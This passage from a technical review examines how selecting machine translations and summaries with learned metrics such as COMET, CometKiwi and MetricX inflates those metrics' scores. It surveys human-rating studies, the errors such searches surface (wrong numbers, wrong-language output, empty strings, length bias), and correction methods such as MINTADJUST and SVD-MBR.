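|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

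MBR with COMET raises COMET by 1.16 points and lowers chrF by 3.48. CometKiwi and MetricX also improve, while BLEURT gets slightly worse. Pombal and colleagues note that a COMET gain of this size between ordinary systems would mean that people prefer the better system more than 90% of the time. They don't trust that estimate here, because COMET was used to choose the translations.

English to Chinese is the most extreme of the four translation directions. In the other three, MBR with COMET lowered chrF by only 0.9 to 1.3 points, and all the learned metrics improved, including BLEURT. Using a 70-billion-parameter version of Tower made little difference, and chrF still fell by 3.6 points for English to Chinese.

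The effect varies between segments, which the averages don't show. Pombal and colleagues compared individual segments before and after MBR with COMET. In about 63% of them, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction. In roughly a third, COMET rose while chrF fell, and these segments account for the disagreement between the averages. Where chrF didn't change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average. There was no such shift between the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tower, neither of which used a metric.

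Some shift is unavoidable because selecting with COMET favours candidates that it scores too highly. The shift therefore shows that COMET's gain is overstated, but not that quality fell.

### Related metrics and language-model judges

Using a different learned metric for the evaluation only partly solves the problem. When Pombal and colleagues selected translations with BLEURT, the relation between COMET and chrF shifted in the same direction as before, though less strongly. COMET played no part in the selection, but COMET and BLEURT have similar training data and architectures, so they probably share some errors.

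The overall correlation between two metrics poorly predicts whether selecting text with one will raise the other. Across translations of the same English sentence, COMET's rank correlation was 0.67 with chrF and 0.56 with CometKiwi, but selecting with COMET lowered chrF and raised CometKiwi. COMET and chrF may agree because both compare a translation with the reference. The important question after a search is whether two metrics overrate the same texts, which their overall correlation doesn't measure.

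Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they replaced chrF with human scores from WMT's 2024 English–Chinese test. They compared a version of Tower that used MBR with COMET against four systems that had not used COMET. Tower's lead under COMET was larger than expected from the human scores.

Language-model judges are affected too. For Chinese to English, Pombal and colleagues repeated the selection with two of them, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore.

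| Selection | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

When one judge is used to choose the text, that judge's score rises sharply and the other judge's rises a little, while COMET and chrF fall. A developer who checked the text only with the other judge would have seen an improvement. Both judges are much weaker than the prompted models that led WMT's 2026 results, so the size of the effect may differ with current judges.

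### Correcting the distorted score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. To correct COMET, it works as follows:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a regression model to predict COMET's score from the others.
4. For the system that did use COMET, replace its COMET scores with the model's predictions.

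If COMET gives a translation an unusually high score but the other metrics don't, the regression model will predict a lower score than COMET gave. In the main test, the other metrics were chrF, CometKiwi, and reference-based versions of XCOMET and MetricX. The regression model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.

The test used WMT's 2024 data for 11 language pairs, in which people had rated a Tower system that selected its translations by MBR with COMET. For each comparison between Tower and another system, Pombal and colleagues computed how strongly the human ratings favour one of the two, as a p-value $p_h$ between 0 and 1, and did the same for the metric's scores to get $p_m$. The agreement is

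$$1-|p_h-p_m|$$

averaged over all comparisons. A metric therefore does well if it favours the same system as people do with similar confidence. The last column of the table covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Evaluation metric | All systems | Strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
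| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| COMET, corrected by MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Across all systems, the correction makes almost no difference. It does slightly better on the strongest systems, but that column uses at most three comparisons per language pair. The correction changed nothing in six of the 11 pairs, and more than half of the average gain comes from Japanese to Chinese, where agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.27, which is still very poor.

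Other versions did better. Training on translations from all the other systems gave 0.8347, and also restricting the inputs to reference-based metrics gave 0.8656. However, Pombal and colleagues tried many versions on the same test data, so the best result is probably higher than the method would achieve elsewhere. They also acknowledge that the correction is limited because its inputs are distorted too. If every input metric overrates the same translation, the prediction will also be too high.

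The uncorrected COMET row is perhaps the more useful finding, because the usual advice is to switch to another learned metric. COMET ranked the Tower system no more accurately than the metric that had selected its translations.

### More stand-in references

In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) tested five selection metrics with a larger pool of candidates. They used M2M100, a small multilingual model, to draw 256 German translations of each English sentence in a 2022 WMT test set. They applied MBR decoding with BLEU, chrF, BLEURT, COMET and BERTScore in turn, and added CometKiwi for evaluation only.

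The metric used to select translations usually rose the most. Selecting with BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 points over a baseline without MBR but lowered BLEU by 1.4. Selecting with COMET raised COMET by 8.0 points and lowered BLEU by 0.5. Soetedjo and colleagues call this overfitting, but selecting with COMET also improved the four remaining metrics, including CometKiwi by 4.9 points. The baseline translations came from a weak model, so there was plenty of room for real improvement.

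Their results don't support their further claim that a larger search makes overfitting worse by giving the decoder more opportunities to exploit the metric. They kept the number of candidates at 256 and varied only the number of stand-in references, from 4 to 32 to 256. Adding references makes each candidate's average score less noisy, but it doesn't give the search more texts to choose from.

Standard MBR scored higher on all six evaluation metrics with 256 references than with four, whichever of the five selection metrics it used. When COMET selected the translations, its score did not rise much more than the other metrics' scores. COMET rose by 0.78 and BLEU by 0.79.

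Testing the claim would require more candidates with a fixed set of references. Pombal and colleagues come closer by also running their English–Chinese experiment with 50 candidates instead of 20. Under MBR with COMET, COMET rose from 88.38 to 88.72, chrF recovered from 39.75 to 40.35, and the other seven metrics improved. But the larger pool also supplied more stand-in references, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of more candidates from that of more references either. A pool of 50 is also too small to reveal rare failures.

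### Removing noise from the comparisons

Soetedjo and colleagues' remedy, SVD-MBR, starts from the table of scores that MBR decoding produces, with one row per candidate and one column per stand-in reference. Let $m_{ij}$ be the score of candidate $i$ against reference $j$, after rescaling the whole table to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the variation they explain:

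$$m_{ij}=\sum_{r}\sigma_r\,a_{ir}\,b_{jr}$$

Each pattern $r$ gives every candidate a number $a_{ir}$ and every reference a number $b_{jr}$, and $\sigma_r$ measures the pattern's size. SVD-MBR keeps only the first $k$ patterns, with $k$ between 1 and 3, and then averages each row as usual. This assumes that the large patterns reflect real agreement among the translations and the small ones mostly reflect the metric's errors. With 256 references, the first pattern explains 76.5% of the variation for COMET and 48.4% for BLEU.

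When $k=1$, the method ranks candidates by the first pattern. This is the same as ranking them by a weighted sum of their scores, because the decomposition gives $\sigma_1a_{i1}=\sum_j b_{j1}m_{ij}$. Ordinary MBR decoding weights all references equally, whereas this version gives more weight to references that follow the main pattern.

The gains are small. With BLEURT as the selection metric and $k=1$, BLEU rose by 0.56 points, about two fifths of what it had lost, while BLEURT's 7.4-point gain shrank by 1.0. With COMET and $k=2$, BLEURT and CometKiwi rose by 0.13 and 0.12, and COMET itself by 0.17. The method didn't help when BLEU was the selection metric. It also changes few translations. With COMET and $k=1$, the outcome was the same for about 1,780 of 2,037 sentences.

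For German to English, the gains were clearest when BERTScore was the selection metric, with $k=1$ raising both BLEU and COMET by about 0.4 points. Results on news summaries were similar, and BERTScore again gave the most reliable improvement.

### From MBR decoding to direct optimisation

The last two studies mostly optimise through MBR decoding, so they provide less evidence about reference-free metrics than Deutsch and colleagues' experiments do. Pombal and colleagues did use reference-free metrics for selection in one experiment, but they were filtering training data.

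After a search on CometKiwi, a rise in a related metric such as COMET-22 or XCOMET is probably weak evidence of better translations. This caveat applies to the results for QE-fusion and QUEST.

The size of the distortion may be different when text is optimised directly against a reference-free metric. In MBR decoding, a strange candidate has to score well on average against many other samples from the generator, most of which are ordinary translations. A reference-free metric gives each candidate a single score without comparing it to other samples, so one scoring error can determine which candidate is chosen. This suggests that direct optimisation is riskier for the same number of candidates, although none of these experiments compares the two methods.

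Direct optimisation can't benefit from extra stand-in references, because it uses no references. SVD-MBR doesn't apply either, because with one score per candidate the table has a single column, which the decomposition returns unchanged. MINTADJUST could correct CometKiwi as it does COMET, since it only needs scores from other metrics. But without human references, those metrics must all be reference-free. In Pombal and colleagues' test, the reference-free version reached 0.8199, slightly below uncorrected COMET.

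### What a fall in BLEU or chrF means

Much of the evidence for over-optimisation in these studies is a fall in BLEU or chrF, but these metrics also penalise correct paraphrases. Agrawal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a metric ranked the same systems differently when one correct set of references was replaced with another. When chrF falls by 3.5 points for English to Chinese, the translations may be worse, or they may be equally good but worded less like the reference.

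chrF's record in the 2024 data makes it a poor tiebreaker. Its agreement with human ratings was 0.60 in comparisons involving the Tower system, against about 0.82 for the learned metrics. Pombal and colleagues themselves suggest that string-matching metrics may be biased against translations selected with a learned metric.

A learned metric can rise without chrF falling. In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) trained a translation model to favour outputs that scored highly on a reference-free version of XCOMET. For translation out of English, chrF fell from 49.49 to 47.69. When they removed the human translations from the training candidates, chrF rose from the original 49.49 to 50.67, and the XCOMET score still improved.

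The BLEU score of a single sentence may not show whether a translation has kept the source's meaning. For "My water heater is set pretty low", MBR decoding with COMET chose a German sentence that means "My water temperature is pretty low". Soetedjo and colleagues' correction switched to one that keeps "set pretty low", and BLEU rose from 26.7 to 61.5. In this case, the translation with the lower BLEU score had lost some of the meaning. But when BLEU was the selection metric, the correction replaced a good translation of "Do I have to pay any duties or customs?" with "Muss ich Zölle oder Zölle bezahlen?", which means "Do I have to pay customs or customs?" Both translations have a BLEU score of 14.5. The good translation has a COMET score of 94.1 and the replacement 59.4, but COMET would not be an independent check if it had been used to select the translation.

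## Experiments with human raters

People can judge a selected text directly, so their ratings don't depend on whether two metrics make the same mistakes. But the studies that collect these ratings are small, with between 30 and 400 inputs per language pair or dataset, and none rates the same method at several pool sizes.

### One metric or several

In 2022, *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compared two ways of reranking translations without references. Fixed reranking selects the candidate with the highest COMET-QE score. Tuned reranking uses a weighted sum of four reference-free metrics $M_1,\dots,M_4$, one of which is COMET-QE, and the generator's own log-probability:

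$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y_i}\left(w_0\log p(y_i\mid x)+\sum_{k=1}^{4}w_k\,M_k(x,y_i)\right)$$

The researchers tuned the weights on separate sentences with human references, to maximise the selected translations' scores under reference-based COMET. Tuned reranking then needs no references. Both methods chose from 200 candidates. The study also included MBR decoding with COMET on 50 candidates, and a two-stage method that applies MBR decoding to the tuned reranker's best candidates.

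Professional translators rated 300 sentences per language pair, from 1 (no shared meaning) to 5 (accurate and natural). The large generators came from Facebook's winning 2019 competition entry, and the small ones were trained on just over 200,000 sentence pairs.

| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no metric | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
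| COMET-QE alone | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned combination | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Tuned combination, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.09 |
| Human reference | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |

Human raters scored translations chosen with COMET-QE alone lower than beam search output in all four columns, though by only 0.01 in one. The reference-based COMET score rose in all four. For English to Russian, COMET rose from 0.54 to 0.62 while the human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25. This is metric interference, since COMET and COMET-QE are closely related.

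Raters scored the tuned combination higher than beam search in every column, although only the gains with the small generators were statistically significant. MBR decoding also helped the small generators but made almost no difference to the large ones.

Professional annotators then marked individual errors in the large generators' translations. For English to Russian, they found 49 critical errors in the beam search output, 80 after selection by COMET-QE alone, and 45 after selection by the tuned combination. For English to German, they found 139, 204 and 109 major errors, respectively.

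COMET-QE failed as the only objective, but it must have some use, because it is part of the combination that worked. The experiment doesn't show what prevented the damage, because the combination adds three other metrics, the generator's probability and tuned weights all at once.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, made a similar comparison with a much stronger generator, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They drew 128 candidates per segment and collected MQM ratings for 400 segments in each of six language pairs. One rater judged all versions of a given segment, which makes the versions easier to compare, but without a second rater there is no way to tell how reliable the judgements are.

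To combine metrics, Kovacs and colleagues rank the 128 candidates under each metric separately and select the one with the best average rank, so the metrics don't need a common scale. The next table gives the average error score over the six language pairs (lower is better).

| Selection | Error score |
|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 1.52 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.77 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 |
| Best 32 under MetricX-QE, then MBR with MetricX | 1.53 |
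| Best average rank under many metrics | 1.27 |
| Best 32 under several QE metrics, then MBR with several metrics | 1.27 |
| Human reference | 1.80 |

The raters found translations selected with MetricX-QE, a reference-free metric, significantly worse than greedy translations, even though six other learned metrics scored them higher. The error score rose most for English to Malayalam, from 1.74 to 2.60. The raters judged translations selected with the largest version of CometKiwi for only two language pairs. The error score rose for both, from 2.22 to 2.96 for English to German and from 2.56 to 2.98 for Chinese to English.

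Adding a second metric from the same family helped little. MetricX-QE followed by MetricX performed about as well as greedy decoding, whereas the broader ensembles cut the error score by about a sixth. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that each metric gives overly high scores to different bad translations, so combining metrics filters out most of them.

One of their examples fits this explanation. A customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese source says that the seller answered "not yet" and can send it in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. MetricX scored this translation better than the correct greedy one (0.26 against 0.66, where lower is better), but CometKiwi and COMET scored it worse (0.70 against 0.83 and 0.68 against 0.74, where higher is better). The ensembles chose translations without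 the stock error.

These ensembles are not purely reference-free, because they include MBR decoding. Kovacs and colleagues also built ensembles from QE metrics alone, but didn't have people rate the results. So the best evidence from human raters for combining only reference-free metrics still comes from the tuned reranker from 2022.

### Factual errors in summaries

Summarisation has a similar problem, with even fewer ratings. In *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking*, Pernes, Mendes and Martins (2022) selected summaries for consistency and relevance. Their consistency metric averages a model's estimated confidence that the article supports each token of the summary. Their relevance metric also needs a human-written summary, which a new article doesn't have. They therefore trained a small model to rank candidates as the sum of the two metrics would, using only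 the article and the candidate.

The generator, BART, produced eight candidate summaries per article. Two linguists compared the selected summary with BART's ordinary beam search output for 30 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail summaries usually have three or more sentences, while XSum summaries have a single sentence that tends to reword the article heavily.

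On CNN/DailyMail, the linguists found the selected summary more factually consistent in 13% of comparisons and less consistent in 7%, with ties in the rest. They also judged it more relevant in 30% and less relevant in 18%. On XSum, the average consistency score over the full test set rose from 83.2 to 86.0, but the linguists saw almost no change in consistency, favouring the selected summary in 15% of comparisons and BART's own in 13%.

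A comparison with CLIFF, a summariser trained to avoid factual errors, suggests why. The selected summary had a higher consistency score than CLIFF's for 22 of the 30 XSum articles, yet the linguists preferred CLIFF's on consistency by 27% to 10%. In three cases, both linguists found CLIFF's summary more consistent. The selected summary contained obvious inventions in all three, but the metric still scored it higher in two.

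With two judges and 30 articles, 27% is about 16 of 60 judgements. Pernes and colleagues also optimised the metric only weakly, with eight candidates. The XSum result is therefore better described as a failure to improve than as a decline. It still means that a metric can be too inaccurate to help even when it is optimised weakly.

### Up to 1,024 candidates

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) selected translations from a much larger pool. They translated with five sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and used CometKiwi-22 to select the best of up to 1,024 samples. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments per model on the 0–100 ESA scale.

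| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Selection brought the two largest models to about the level of the human references, which scored 73.5. With selection, each of the four smaller models also beat a single sample from the next size up. Failures as common and severe as those in the rare-failure calculation would have lowered these ratings, so CometKiwi probably has no such failures for Japanese translations from these models.

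Fifty segments are too few to measure small differences reliably. Raters scored the 7-billion model below the 3-billion one on single samples, which is implausible and suggests that some of the averages are several points off. The gains of 5 or 6 points for the two largest models are therefore uncertain individually, although all five models improved.

The ratings also don't show how quality changes between 1 and 1,024 candidates. Across six high-resource language pairs, BLEU and ChrF++ rose until about 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly, while the learned metrics kept rising. If true quality also peaked near 32 and then lost part of its gain, the ratings in the table would look the same. Ratings at $N=32$ would have shown whether this happened, but Tan and colleagues had the budget to rate only the two extremes.

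### When the winner is in the wrong language

The same procedure went wrong for English to Icelandic. ChrF++ dropped substantially as $N$ grew for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues traced the drop to translations that switch into other languages, especially Chinese. They illustrate it with a passage about prison oversight, which says that oversight doesn't only benefit prisoners and that an oversight office can help overburdened jails with advice, including policies that protect staff and reduce reoffending. These are the translations that CometKiwi selected:

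| $N$ | CometKiwi score | Selected text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.298 | Icelandic-looking text full of invented words such as "Ivnustingur" |
| 4 | 0.311 | More text of the same kind |
| 16 | 0.357 | The same, with the English words "Task force" in it |
| 64 | 0.361 | The same, with the Polish word "tylko" ("only") in the first sentence |
| 256 | 0.414 | Garbled Icelandic with a long Chinese passage in the middle |
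| 1,024 | 0.804 | Chinese throughout, apart from the first two letters |

The first four selections are useless as translations, and their scores barely differ. The score jumps to 0.80 at the end, when the pool contains an output that is almost entirely Chinese. Apart from a grammatical slip at the start, this output conveys the English passage quite accurately. CometKiwi's input doesn't specify that the translation should be in Icelandic, so the score may be reasonable for a Chinese translation, even though the text is worthless to an Icelandic reader.

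For this passage, outputs almost entirely in Chinese seem to be rare, since none scored highest among 256 candidates. Limiting the number of candidates to 64, or using a program to detect each candidate's language, would have kept Chinese text out of the result. But the translation would still have been unusable, because the best-scoring remaining candidate was garbled. Apparently, either the model had not produced a good Icelandic translation or CometKiwi had not given one the highest score.

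No one rated the Icelandic translations, and one passage can't show how often this happens. The drop in ChrF++ is stronger evidence than usual here, because Chinese characters cannot match an Icelandic reference. The learned evaluation metrics rose steadily with $N$, even though they use the human reference, so checking with them would not have revealed the problem.

### Asking for a better version

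In all of these studies, the generator produced its candidates without seeing its earlier attempts. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) compared this independent ("parallel") sampling with sequential sampling, in which the model translates the text once and then receives the request "Please translate again for a better version", with all its earlier attempts in view. Each method produced 30 translations with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and a larger version of CometKiwi selected one.

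Volunteer native speakers of German, Dutch, Russian, Chinese or Arabic compared pairs of translations without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged accuracy, fluency and style separately. Each comparison used 100 segments per language, although the German ratings are incomplete. The table gives the raw counts summed over the five languages, excluding ties and unclear cases. The first number in each cell is the count for the method named first.

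| Comparison | Accuracy | Fluency | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt against first, no selection | 100–95 | 88–42 | 77–40 |
| Sequential with selection against first attempt | 129–72 | 126–28 | 102–76 |
| Sequential against parallel, both with selection | 88–119 | 60–22 | 98–74 |

A second attempt without selection made translations more fluent but hardly more accurate. With 30 attempts and selection, accuracy improved too. The annotators didn't rate 30 attempts without selection, so the effect of the extra attempts can't be separated from the effect of selection. However, CometKiwi plausibly removed some attempts that had become less faithful to the source.

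The last row shows that sequential sampling produced more fluent translations, while parallel sampling produced more accurate ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source text loses influence as the conversation fills with earlier translations. Each new attempt may then be partly a rewording of the last one, and small changes of meaning can accumulate.

The accuracy gap is less worrying because it comes from minor differences, where parallel sampling won 79 to 44. On major and critical differences combined, sequential sampling was slightly ahead, 44 to 40. For Arabic, it was also ahead on accuracy overall. However, small changes of meaning are hard for a reader to notice in a fluent translation, and the selector evidently didn't catch all of them.

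The automatic metrics ranked the two methods differently. Parallel sampling scored slightly higher on COMET, at 83.5 to 83.3, but sequential sampling did clearly better on MetricX, with error scores of 2.69 against 3.01. When Wu and colleagues kept only the first and latest attempts in context, sequential sampling did better on both metrics. This may mean accuracy recovered, but the annotators didn't rate that version.

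### Why selection helped in some studies and hurt in others

The results for CometKiwi appear to conflict, probably in part because the studies used different baselines. Tan and colleagues found large gains for Japanese with the 2022 version, while Kovacs and colleagues found losses for two other language pairs with a larger, later version. Tan and colleagues compared selection with a single random sample at temperature 1.0, as did Wu and colleagues. Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding, and the 2022 translation study used beam search.

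Random sampling sometimes picks an improbable token and makes a mistake that greedy decoding would have avoided. Wu and colleagues got better results at lower temperatures when they used no selector. Some of the 16.5 points that the 3-billion-parameter model gained therefore came from avoiding mistakes that sampling had introduced. Annotators did not rate greedy translations in either study, so the gain over ordinary use of these models could be much smaller than the gain shown in the table.

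The generator's competence also matters, but a better generator doesn't always gain more. Selection only helps if some of the candidates are good. The small models apparently produced some good candidates in Japanese, where their average output was poor but their selected output was decent. In Icelandic they seem to have produced none, and the highest-scoring text was no longer in Icelandic. Selection should therefore help most when the generator can produce a good translation but often doesn't. The largest model had less room to improve in Japanese, but it was the only one whose ChrF++ held up in Icelandic.

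The effect of the metric's language coverage is harder to isolate. The large loss with MetricX-QE in Malayalam looks like a coverage problem, since few human ratings exist for that language. But a metric built for Indian languages also made the Malayalam translations worse, raising the error score from 1.74 with greedy decoding to 2.29. For Swahili, MetricX-QE lowered the error score slightly, from 1.03 to 0.95, while a reference-free metric built for African languages raised it to 1.44. CometKiwi failed on German and on Chinese to English, which are among the best-covered pairs, so good coverage is clearly not enough for reliable selection, though it may be necessary.

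Kovacs and colleagues put more weight on the quality of the translations before selection. In earlier studies, human references were still rated above the machine translations, and selection with a single metric improved the output. In their own study, greedy translations had fewer errors on average than the references. They suggest that the older gains came largely from fluency and style, and that modern language models are already fluent, so selection now brings little improvement to offset the metric's errors.

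Their ratings partly support this. Under MetricX-QE, the error score for accuracy rose from 0.80 to 1.06, while the score for style, terminology and similar matters fell from 0.43 to 0.38. Fluency improved for German and for Chinese to English but worsened slightly on average across the six language pairs.

Good translations are also harder to rank. Among the translations that the raters judged, most of which a metric had selected, MetricX-QE's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.29 for Chinese to English and only 0.05 for English to German. These figures approximately measure how well the metric orders the texts that score near the top, which is what matters for a search.

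*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a metric ranked the translation that people had rated highest first. For each of about 200 English paragraphs per language pair, the test used eight translations drawn at random from those that people had already rated in the 2025 competition. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. CometKiwi-22 ranked the top-rated translation first 15.2% of the time for Chinese and 11.0% for Russian. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the translations in pairs, reached 18% to 22% for Chinese and 36% to 37% for Russian.

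For Chinese, the largest CometKiwi had a rank correlation of 0.07 with the human ratings. Under the Gaussian model, using it to choose among eight candidates would improve the output by about 0.1 standard deviations. Gemini's correlation of 0.31 would give an improvement of about 0.44.

The test is harsh in some respects. The translations came from up to 18 different systems instead of one generator, and they were whole paragraphs, while CometKiwi-22 was trained on single sentences. It may therefore have failed as much because of the length of the candidates as because of their quality.

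## What the searches find: errors the metrics reward

Ratings show whether selection has made the texts worse, and reading the texts shows how. If a metric barely penalises a certain error, that error should be more common in the selected texts than in the generator's usual output. Search is therefore a useful way to test a metric, because researchers don't have to guess beforehand which errors it misses. But these experiments can't show how often a search selects such errors in normal use, because they are designed to bring the errors out.

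### Wrong numbers and names

Some weaknesses show up with ordinary samples. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, trained two translation models between German and English, one for each direction. They sampled 100 translations for each of about 1,000 sentences per direction and used MBR decoding to pick one. With COMET as the metric, some of the chosen translations had a wrong number or name, even though most of the 100 samples had the right one. For a German sentence about a musician leaving a band in 1970, MBR decoding with the string-matching metric chrF++ kept the year, but with COMET it chose a translation with the year 1980.

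To see how common this was, they used a script to compare the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and a name-recognition program to compare the people mentioned in the translation with those in the reference. The table gives F1 scores, which reach 100 when the two sets match exactly.

| Selection | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
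|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (beam search) | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with COMET (2020), retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

The script also flags some correct translations, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the number mismatches by hand. They found that about 4.5% of the numbers were wrong in translations selected with either string-matching metric, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version, which was trained on MQM ratings.

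To measure how much COMET penalises each kind of error, they then changed one detail in a human translation and recorded how far its average score against the 100 samples fell. Replacing a noun lowered the score by about 0.33, replacing a name by 0.11, and replacing a number by 0.05. Changing a single digit lowered it by between 0.01 and 0.02. Two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.11 on average, so a slight preference for one wording can easily outweigh a wrong digit. Changes to numbers and names still lowered the score much less than changes to nouns when human translations replaced the samples as references, so poor stand-in references are not the main cause of the difference.

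Retraining helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples with altered numbers and names to the 640,000 original ones and lowered their ratings. With the largest penalty, shown in the last row of the table, the results were better than with the original COMET in every column but still worse than with beam search. Adding more altered data didn't improve them further. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model underlying COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, which later training can't easily undo.

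Ordinary sampling can produce these errors, but the error rates depend on the generator. The study used unrestricted sampling from fairly small models, and a current model probably gets far fewer numbers wrong. The study also covers only reference-based versions of COMET from 2020 and 2021, so it doesn't show whether CometKiwi or a current prompted judge has the same weakness.

### Empty outputs and the wrong language

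Zouhar and colleagues tested cruder failures by replacing one system's translations from the 2023 WMT competition. For German to English, CometKiwi-22 gave the real translations an average score of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave fluent but unrelated sentences 0.45 and empty strings 0.54, although a human rater following the guidelines would give an empty translation zero.

For 8 of the 550 German segments, the empty string scored higher than the real translation. In the other seven translation directions, this happened in fewer than 0.4% of cases. It should be rarer in a search, where an empty candidate must outscore every other candidate, not just one translation. A program can also remove empty candidates before the metric scores them.

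Text in the wrong language is harder to catch, especially if the two languages are similar. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced Ukrainian translations with Russian ones, the COMET-22 score fell only from 0.832 to 0.807, even though the metric was given a Ukrainian reference. Chinese translations scored 0.540, still above unrelated Ukrainian sentences at 0.472. They left CometKiwi out of this test because its input doesn't indicate the target language. Ordinary sampling is enough to produce this failure, as the Icelandic example showed.

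Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving a score of zero to empty outputs and to any output that a language-identification program classifies as the wrong language. They also recommend checking with BLEU or chrF, but a system can't do this at test time because both metrics need a reference.

Developers have also tried to fix such weaknesses in the metrics themselves. Juraska and colleagues added artificial bad translations to the training data of MetricX-24, including some that were empty, fluent but unrelated, missing text or repeated twice. The previous version had covered only the empty ones. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, trained a language model to write an analysis of a translation before scoring it. The prompt names both languages and includes an instruction to penalise untranslated text, which gives the model the information that CometKiwi lacks. They report that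 it performs well on stress tests that include empty and wrong-language outputs, while existing metrics still fail on some unusual inputs, such as a copy of the source.

However, newer metrics are not always more robust. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested metrics from the 2025 competition on Japanese-to-Chinese translations from models at early stages of training. The worst of these models produced almost nothing but nonsense, yet UvA-MT scored this output about as high as output from the good systems in the competition. UvA-MT is a new reference-free metric based on the average probability that a language model assigns to each token. CometKiwi-22 and MetricX-25 were also unreliable at ranking the weakest models.

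In another test, Knowles and colleagues paired Chinese text with an empty source, so all of the text was invented. A prompted judge built on Gemma 3 gave every text its lowest score. UvA-MT and Polycand-2, a reference-free relative of COMET, gave some of the longer texts scores near the middle of the range for real competition entries. The test used only 40 texts, but it shows that a metric from 2025 can still give a respectable score to text with no basis in the source.

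### Length

Metrics can also favour translations of a certain length. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) began by testing whether scores fall as a good translation gets longer. They used professional translations from English into ten languages and assumed these translations had no errors. For each document, they scored the first segment, then the first two together, and so on up to five.

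All six metrics they tested gave five segments a lower score than one, in every language. On a 100-point scale, the drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points for the reference-free version of MetricX-24 and 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi. The other four metrics were language models that list errors, and the drop reached 13.5 points for one based on Qwen3-8B. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale.

Part of the drop may be justified. The raters in Kovacs and colleagues' study found errors in human references too, so longer human translations probably contain more errors. The drop also matters little for a search, because a long source lowers the scores of all its candidates.

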